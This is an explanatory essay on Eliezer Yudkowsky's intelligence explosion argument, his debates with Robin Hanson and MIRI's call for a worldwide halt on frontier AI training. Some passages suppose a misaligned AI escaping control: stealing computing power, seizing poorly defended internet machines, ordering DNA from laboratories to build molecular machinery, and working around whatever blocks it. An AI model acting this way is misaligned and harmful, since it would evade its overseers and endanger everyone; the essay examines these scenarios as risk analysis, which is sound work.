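# Eliezer Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion and a global pause on frontier AI training

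## The claim, the person and the terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He argues that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, or build better successors, until it far exceeds human ability, and that this could take years or less. He expects such an AI, if built with present methods, to kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wants governments to stop the training of more capable AI models worldwide through treaties, laws and, as a last resort, force.

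The argument for an intelligence explosion is much older than the demand for a global pause. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway machine improvement in 1965, and Yudkowsky took up the idea in 1996 as a teenager, when he hoped it would happen. He called for a worldwide stop to frontier AI training in a 2023 essay in TIME magazine. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

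The case comes down to six premises:

1. AI can reach human level.
2. Human level is no ceiling.
3. AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement.
4. This feedback can carry AI from human level to far beyond it within years or less.
5. Nobody yet knows how to make such an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and one that pursued something else would kill everyone.
6. Only a worldwide halt to the training of the most capable models prevents this.

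All six appear in some form in *The Problem*, MIRI's current statement of its position. In it, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in soon.

The danger in premise 5 does not depend on premises 3 and 4. In an earlier summary, MIRI based its concern on four claims: humans have general intelligence and AI at the time did not, AI could become much more intelligent than humans, it would then have a dominant advantage, and it would not be beneficial by default. None of these claims involves self-improvement. If human engineers built a superintelligence by hand over fifty years, premise 5 would still apply to it. Premises 3 and 4, which concern growth, determine how long people have to notice a problem and fix it. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem* guessed that three years of work on near-human systems,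 before they became obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

### Training, compute and levels of ability

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and have the network predict each next word in a text, while an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the network can write prose and code. Developers then train it further by having people rate its answers and using the procedure to shift the parameters towards answers people would rate highly. They also reward the model for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests.

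Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so MIRI describes these systems as grown, not designed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likewise said that people designed the learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution, but that they don't really understand how the networks it produces do what they do.

Compute is the amount of computation needed to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word-pieces in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so it would take about 190 years to train this model. Ten thousand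 H100s would take about a week at full speed and somewhat longer in practice. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents. A frontier training run is the training of a model at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Human intelligence is general in the sense that people use one set of abilities for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery; as MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* points out, they did not evolve a separate mental module for each. "Human level" is at best a rough measure, since a machine may be far above people at one task and below them at another.

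Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than the best humans at all intellectual tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves open whether it runs on one computer or many and whether it is conscious, but he excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects. Nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example.

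MIRI expects AI to surpass human intelligence partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains. MIRI also cites the precedent of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days.

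Go is an easier case than research, though. Its rules are fixed, and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result at the end of each game. Feedback in research is slower and less clear. MIRI partly accepts this, saying that a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. This is more of a problem for premise 4 than for premise 2, since a machine held up by slow experiments can still end up far more capable than the best human scientist.

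Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each gain in ability helps produce the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that quickly takes AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff, which can be fast or slow, is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. A system can give the approved answers on an ethics test without having the values behind them, so a chatbot's politeness does not show that it is aligned.

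### Good's argument and its missing step

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good also anticipated the alignment problem, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

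Many people have since questioned the "unquestionably", as Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good's reasoning gives a sequence of machines, each better than the one before. It does not say how much better, and a sequence can rise forever without getting far. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by an amount g, and each later gain is r times the gain before it. The total is then

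g + rg + r²g + r³g + …

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). If r is one half, for example, a thousand generations of self-designing machines add less than twice the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Good showed, at most, that every term is above zero. He also needed to show that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

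The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In the notation above, this means r is 1. Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the further intelligence gained by using intelligence to improve intelligence, and he presents the size of these returns as an open problem.

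There is a second gap, in time. Even with r at 1, machines that each take ten years to design the next would produce a steady climb and no explosion. Yudkowsky's earliest version of the argument dealt with time and very little else. In a passage that Robin Hanson (1996), later his main opponent on this question, quoted on a mailing list, he reasoned that computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and

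2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Yudkowsky calculated that computer power would "go to infinity" four years after machines matched human researchers. Hanson replied that computer power does not equal smartness and that the argument needed more detail. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every doubling, forever, requires the same amount of thought. The same step is missing from Good's argument. Yudkowsky gave up the calculation as a forecast in September 1998, writing that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that nothing justified continuing the doubling time without end.

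Some evidence suggests that returns on effort diminish. A critique on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined more than thirty years of computer chess. Hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, but playing strength, measured on the Elo scale that ranks players by results, rose only linearly. If machine design resembles chess, exponential effort would produce only linear progress, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

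Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its returns look linear or explosive depends partly on what one chooses to measure. In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiply the odds by 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The chess programs also did not design their successors, so their record bears on the returns to effort but cannot show the effect of that feedback.

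### How an enthusiast became a warner

*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview by John Horgan in Scientific American, introduces Yudkowsky as self-taught, with no college education. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When people asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought it was obvious that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

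By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for this, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same and no choice matters, so one may reason as if life has a meaning. Humans had failed to discover that meaning but a superintelligence could, so he concluded that people should build one at full speed. He later saw that he had assumed, without realizing it, that any mind that worked out what is right would be bound to do it.

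The best evidence of Yudkowsky's views in this period is a message he wrote at the time. Bostrom had told him that a very intelligent being might still be wicked, and that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He said that programmers should make an AI seek correct answers rather than human values, and that making sure it would be kind to humans would be immoral. He thought delay would most likely make things worse, and he compared the coming transition to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. He now holds views close to Bostrom's position at the time on nearly every point.

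Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. MIRI says the aim was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on its tax form was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The word "Friendly" reflects a doubt that Yudkowsky already had. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life turned out to be meaningless, and that Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would surely be one of them. So he started to work out a fallback morality for the AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his 2001 design for a benevolent AI, came from this period, when he had doubts but still meant to build one.

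Yudkowsky (2008) dates the break to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would have done, and concluded that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." He explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that this came from seeing intelligence as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Nothing in such a process makes the outcomes good. His old design would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity on the way.

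He also warns there that he is unsure of the order of these events and even of the years. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places the final realisation in 2003, and MIRI dates its own turn to alignment to "around 2003". All of this fits Yudkowsky turning to alignment in late 2002 and MIRI in 2003, though that dating rests on memories written down years later.

Yudkowsky still expected machine intelligence to far surpass the human level, but he no longer believed that it would be good. He later asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied. The first item included the claim that AIs are not automatically nice, the opposite of what Yudkowsky had believed as a teenager. Caplan (2016) agreed with that part.

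For most of the next two decades MIRI looked for a technical solution. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed". According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post. MIRI turned to policy and public persuasion in 2023. Yudkowsky's own odds are worse than the institute's. A New York Times profile excerpted by Currier (2025) begins with him telling the reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him.

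*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That evidence is a good reason not to accept a figure like 99.5 percent on his authority. It does not count against the six premises, because their truth does not depend on who states them.

### Pause, halt and pacing

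People who want slower AI development want quite different things, which are often confused in public debate. A pause is a temporary stop to frontier training, say for six months. Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it, for instance by limiting how fast training runs may grow. Yudkowsky asks for a halt, which is a stop with no fixed end. Governments would lift it only once they judged it safe to build superintelligence.

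MIRI has given several conditions for ending the pause. In its account of its history and aims, it says development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. *The Problem* calls for, at a minimum, a scientific consensus that building superintelligence will not destroy us. The 2024 strategy update adds that malicious or incautious people must be unable to get hold of the systems. Solving alignment would not by itself meet this last condition, since a thief could still steal a model and give it other goals. MIRI also concedes that regulators may have trouble telling when the threshold has been reached.

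The halt would probably be long. MIRI can easily imagine alignment taking several generations of researchers, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should first make people smarter, then let those people attempt the problem. Neither they nor MIRI want the halt to last forever. MIRI wrote in the same update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. As a fallback, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects or the whole field if they later decide to.

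Someone who accepts the first four premises and believes that alignment needs a few more years of work can reasonably support pacing or a pause. Yudkowsky thinks a six-month pause would delay the catastrophe by about six months, unless governments used the time to arrange a halt.

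## 2001 to 2008: the first full argument and Robin Hanson's objections

Around 2000 Yudkowsky settled on the kind of machine he expected to start an intelligence explosion, which he called a seed AI. A seed AI is a program that understands its own code well enough to rewrite it, and that starts well below its programmers' level and ends far above it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected a seed AI to improve itself until it could decide on its own what to do next.

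A seed AI had little in common with the neural networks that companies train today, because people would write it by hand and know what each part was for. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the parts to work first in isolation and then all together to produce one "choreographed" thought, whose every step the programmers had planned.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of the term, quotes Yudkowsky's description of a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He thought self-improvement would matter only once the program already had a good deal of general intelligence, so he did not regard it as an easy way to get AI. Until then, the program would resemble an optimising compiler, a tool that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Such a compiler can speed up its own code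 once, but the faster version makes the same changes as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

A more capable seed AI would find real improvements to its own design, use them up, and wait for the programmers to make it smarter. The explosion would begin when each batch of improvements made the AI smart enough to find the next batch unaided. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew where that point lay, or how fast progress would be after it.

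### Why he thought history was a poor guide

Human knowledge also builds on itself, and its growth has sped up for thousands of years. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement, because each discovery makes others easier but the brain that makes the discoveries stays much the same. Evolution is similar, since mutation and selection act on a growing stock of useful genes but change little themselves. In strong self-improvement, which he thought had no precedent in nature, each gain also makes the improver more capable.

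From this he concluded only that the record of culture, which has grown roughly exponentially while the brain stayed fixed, sets neither a minimum speed for a seed AI's early stages nor a maximum for its later ones. He thought a seed AI could well improve more slowly than culture at first, because it would start out stupid.

None of this guarantees that the fast stage ever arrives. The AI researcher J. S. Hall pointed out that people might be able to build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI might be able to build another equal to itself, even if neither the people nor the AI could improve themselves without limit.

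Later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than Yudkowsky did. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the term to his 2001 work but applies it even where humans still do almost all the work of improving AI. A company whose models write some of their successors' code meets that definition. Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand its own mind and redesign it, which is a much stronger condition.

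### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky built these ideas into an argument about risk in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complains that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of Einstein instead of humans in general, so they picture a superintelligence as an unusually good professor. He argues that the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. He also rejects the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun, because human intelligence produced guns.

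How an AI uses its abilities depends on its goals, which its makers may get wrong without noticing. Yudkowsky calls the leap from "could" to "would" the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the example of arguing that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make them the size of cities. It is the same mistake to conclude that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, merely because it could.

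He illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he says may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classified every photograph they had held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

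Yudkowsky used the tank story to criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give machines an inborn love of human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Such an AI might behave well while it was weak and could produce smiling faces only by helping people, but as a superintelligence it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system keeps learning from the results of its actions.

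If AI improves slowly, programmers can notice such a mistake and correct it. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a sharp jump. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large. Steady selection produced this modest difference, which took humans "from caves to skyscrapers". A promising demonstration might also attract enough money to buy a project a thousand times more computing power. But his main argument was that an AI able to improve itself might behave like a nuclear chain reaction.

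### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. Splittings add up over the generations like the gains in Good's argument, with k in place of r. If k is 0.9994, one splitting leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.0006, the number of splittings doubles roughly every 1,150 generations, and in this calculation the growth has no limit.

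In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December the team drew out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. Before the final twelve-inch pull, Fermi announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

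The physicists took years to get to that point and added their material slowly and steadily, but the speed of the reaction that followed did not depend on how fast they had worked. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, the slow pace of AI research tells us little about the pace of an AI that can improve itself. An AI in which each improvement triggered 1.0006 more would behave very differently from one in which it triggered 0.9994 more, although the two might look almost identical beforehand.

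The comparison shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that AI works this way. It treats k as constant while the reaction grows. This is nearly true of a small uranium pile, where one atom is about as easy to split as the next, but improvements to a program vary in difficulty, and the easy ones tend to come first. If k starts at 1.0006 but falls by one millionth with each generation, the reaction grows by only about 20 percent before it begins to fade. The behavior of uranium is not evidence that k would stay above 1 in an AI, so the comparison does not fill the gap in Good's argument.

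The length of a generation matters just as much. It averaged about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile, but if an AI needed a month of experiments to find and check each round of improvements, a k of 1.0006 would give a doubling time of nearly a century.

Fermi could also calculate k from known physics. He knew that a small share of the neutrons come out late, and that these would keep the reaction slow enough to control as long as k was less than about 0.65 percent above the critical value. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* treats this as a reason to stop adding bricks, since the threshold could be anywhere. It also answers the objection that every such process hits a limit by pointing out that a bullet's speed is limited too, yet it still goes through skin. These are good arguments for caution, but they do not show that a threshold is within reach.

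Yudkowsky also assumed a large jump because he thought safety plans ought to survive one. If programmers rely on being able to watch the AI and rewrite it against its will, their plan fails as soon as the AI outgrows them. *Why AI may not foom*, a critical post on the takeoff debate, argues instead that if the chances of surviving a fast takeoff are grim anyway, it may be best to assume a slow one and work on making that safe. Either policy could be wise whether or not a large jump is likely, so neither is evidence of how likely one is.

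The chapter did not ask for a halt. Yudkowsky wrote that governments can control plutonium and enriched uranium, but that the raw materials for AI were already in everyone's wristwatch and dishwasher. He doubted that limits on supercomputers would help, and said he would neither argue for them nor spend much effort opposing them. This fits the seed AI picture, in which the missing ingredient was understanding. Governments have much more to control if AI instead requires tens of thousands of specialised chips.

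### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky's main dispute with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was about whether AI projects would resemble Fermi's nuclear pile, which stood alone, or a hundred piles exchanging neutrons. The hundred piles would have gone critical more or less together, with none far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI's very rapid rise in ability.

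Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson expected it to come first from emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy on a computer, while Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI. They disagreed most over whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

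Hanson also forecast a dramatic speedup. He saw history as steady growth interrupted by rare jumps to a much faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump would come within about a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month, compared with well over a decade now. But he expected the whole economy to speed up, as it did with industry, without any single project growing far faster than the rest.

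### Where sudden jumps might come from

Yudkowsky described several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden gain. In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. He guessed that human ancestors got better at modelling other minds, which helped them to model their own. This would have helped with language, which would have made group politics more demanding and so rewarded cleverness. In a cycle, the output of a step drives more of the same step, as in the reactor. An insight is abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

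All of these have happened with the human brain unchanged. Recursion happens when an AI applies them to its own way of thinking. Yudkowsky explained the effect with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at constant speed, a graph of distance over time is a straight line. If the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the line would become an exponential curve. Human progress is already accelerating, so feeding it back into itself should make the curve much steeper.

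Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would almost always either fizzle out below some threshold or, above it, improve sharply within weeks or even hours. A moderate climb would need returns to diminish at just the right rate. His example of a fizzle was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Eurisko made some discoveries and then stalled because, on Yudkowsky's account, its improvements led to too few further ones.

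Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps. Anyone can get runaway growth on paper by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out everything that slows them down. Yudkowsky could answer that no economy so far could rebuild its workers' brains. That difference is real, but it shows only that the feedback loop would be stronger in AI. He had not measured whether it would be strong enough to overcome every source of delay.

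When people suggested that each small improvement might take exponentially more rewriting, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure, and the later steps towards human intelligence had not taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. This is some evidence about brains up to the human level, but weaker evidence about the steps beyond it, which nothing has yet taken.

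### Testing the theory on the past

Hanson wanted to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. The theory divided change into two levels. Most inventions, like a better claw or a better plough, don't change the process of invention. A few, such as sex in evolution or science among humans, improve the process itself, and Yudkowsky had written that everything goes faster after that. Hanson took this to predict that growth jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science.

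The record did not fit Yudkowsky's theory well. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. At most two were the kind of change Yudkowsky thought important. The jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry were about equally large, though the theory implied that the first should be much larger than the others. Writing appeared around the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers.

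Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory and measuring the wrong thing. A new type of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and is 20 percent better at hunting may replace the old type and still leave fewer wolves, because the supply of prey is fixed. Counting wolves, people or bushels of grain would miss the improvement. He preferred to ask how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He admitted that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation, and thought it mattered mainly because it fed more brains and supported specialists.

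Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the process of invention to cause a speed-up if past changes of that kind did not line up with past speed-ups. He also hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky replied that he was making a rough forecast, and that only precise forecasts, such as of the next doubling time, needed a close fit to data. He argued that if engineers thought a million times faster, technology ought to progress faster, whatever the historical curve looked like.

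That rough prediction is hard to fault, but it is much weaker than a prediction of a takeover within weeks. Hanson's method also had a weakness. His series contained only four jumps, and he thought there was a quarter to a half chance that the next one would not follow the pattern. Yudkowsky objected that the series yielded the same forecast, a doubling time of about a month, whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or pills worth five IQ points each. Hanson answered that his figure was an average over whatever might come next, and that he did not think growth rates were independent of the invention. On this reading the two forecasts were compatible, because the effect of superintelligence could differ greatly from the average over all inventions.

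### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team introduced the public to the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools. He understood the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, earlier than almost anyone, and a skilled team had worked with him for years. If any small group could improve itself past the rest of the world, his seemed the likeliest to do it, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

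Hanson thought that Engelbart had the key ideas, but that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which build up in a large community of makers and users. He thought the same was true of minds. He admired Cyc, the project Lenat began after Eurisko to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he agreed with Lenat that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

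Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's computer mouse to a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools left users' brains unchanged, so each round of improvement still depended on the same slow human thinking. He was just as dismissive of Cyc, because its entries had English names that meant something to human readers, but he did not believe that adding more entries would make a machine understand anything.

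The Engelbart case counts against small teams with good tools, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. Hanson's wider point does not depend on Engelbart. He estimated that an AI would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world from an insignificant start. Twenty deep insights, each doubling the system's power, would multiply it by only about a million. An explosion driven by insight would therefore need a long run of discoveries far more powerful than any that AI researchers had made, and Hanson saw no sign of them in the field.

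### Could one project pull ahead of the world?

Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's total capability and doubles its own every week. If it keeps its discoveries secret, it equals the rest of the world in about 20 weeks. If its discoveries leak out as fast as it makes them, everyone's capability doubles every week and the project still has a millionth of the total.

Hanson thought leaks and trade would keep AI developers fairly evenly matched. He listed factors that let one competitor finish far ahead, such as success that depends on a few crucial design choices, or wins that make further wins easier. Leaks, common standards, shared ownership and a need for one another's products all narrow the gap. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth. Farming and industry left much more room for latecomers, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more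 easily. He also expected AI developers to converge on shared standards, so a project that kept to its own design would have to match alone what thousands of others were building together.

Yudkowsky took his precedents from further back. The first molecule to copy itself had no partners to trade with, because nothing else around it was competing to replicate. Humans later used their brains to outpace every other species, and chimpanzees did not share in the gains. He doubted that AIs with different designs could make much use of one another's mental contents. He also thought that projects racing for a single enormous prize would share less than scientists do, especially if they disagreed about what the AI should value. He thought an AI that got ahead might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

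Rival laboratories can read each other's research and hire away each other's staff, which chimpanzees could not do with humans, so Hanson's precedents look like a closer comparison. But how much leaks protect the laggards depends on how fast the leader grows. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a three-month lead amounts to about 1 percent. For a project that doubles every week, it amounts to a factor of about 8,000, and rivals would have to learn of each advance and put it to use within days. Yudkowsky's claim that one project could win is therefore much more plausible if his claim about speed is right, and Hanson's objections to the speed claim count against both.

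Others have also found this part of the case poorly supported. *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's later version of the argument, notes that people often put more effort into a project without that project taking over the world. For AI to be different, either the growth in effort or the ease of improvement would have to be highly unusual, and the discussion found the argument too qualitative to show that either would be.

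### The 2011 debate and the missing facts

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The result is weak evidence of who was right, because the margins were small and 20 fewer people voted the second time.

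By then the disagreement had narrowed. Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky argued that humans had completely outclassed chimpanzees despite having fairly similar brains, which suggested that a few design changes can make an enormous difference. Hanson credited culture, arguing that once language let people pass on what they had learned accurately enough, knowledge could build up over generations without a great leap in brain design. Both accounts fit the known facts about chimpanzees, and more such facts were unlikely to settle the disagreement.

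Facts about AI could settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, but the relevant ones were not available in 2008. No program was close to general intelligence, so nobody could examine one to see how much of its ability came from its design and how much from what it had learned. Nobody knew whether the first such system would run on a small team's computers or need the resources of a large company, or whether rivals could copy its abilities within weeks. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, has since supplied much of this evidence.

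The chain reaction argument depends most on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, and the size of k once AI does the research was still unknown. Hanson had asked for an argument that growth economists could examine, and in 2013 Yudkowsky tried to provide one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *New report*, the post announcing the paper, he called it the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate.

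## 2013: when self-improvement runs away and when it fades

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. MIRI (2013) released the 93-page report on 29 April 2013. An AI might improve itself by rewriting its own algorithms, renting more computers or designing faster chips. The title refers to microeconomics because that field studies how agents invest resources to get more. Unlike uranium in a reactor, which does not resist a control rod, an AI would look for the investment with the highest return and try to get around whatever blocked it.

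Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so each further step of progress takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains ln(1,000), or about 6.908 units. If it adds this gain to its work and tries again, it gets ln(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and further rounds change only the later decimal places. Engineers in such a world could build a machine equal to John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, and find that it was not worth the money and that millions of copies would achieve little more than one.

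In a "combustion", each investment returns slightly more than was put in, as in the world economy. AI takes over mental work bit by bit and growth speeds up smoothly, much as Hanson expected. In an "explosion", the AI gets large returns quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky imagined it improving its code and renting or stealing computers until it could predict protein structures. It would then email DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery.

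### A simple model of the threshold

A short equation shows where these outcomes separate. It is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own formula. Let I be the AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵃ.

The exponent a stands for the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If a is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If a is below 1 it improves less than twice as fast, and if a is above 1, more than twice as fast. Solving for the time t that the AI needs to reach a given level I gives

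- t = 2(√I − 1) for a = 0.5,
- t = ln I for a = 1,
- t = 2(1 − 1/√I) for a = 1.5.

The last expression never exceeds 2, however large I becomes. The AI therefore passes every finite level before t = 2.

| Time | I if a = 0.5 | I if a = 1 | I if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

The difference comes from how the doubling time changes. When a is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When a is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When a is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

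Even when a is 0.5, the AI keeps improving unless improvements run out, though its growth slows relative to the level it has reached. The equation also does not fix the unit of time, so t = 2 could mean two weeks or two centuries. The value of a could also change. If it were 1.5 up to the human level and 0.5 beyond it, the early growth would be a poor guide to the rest.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

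No real machine could follow the third curve to its end, because its matter and energy are finite and its signals cannot travel faster than light. Yudkowsky accepts this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), writing that growth must end at the latest when it runs out of atoms and negentropy (roughly, usable energy). Chips reach physical limits much sooner. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

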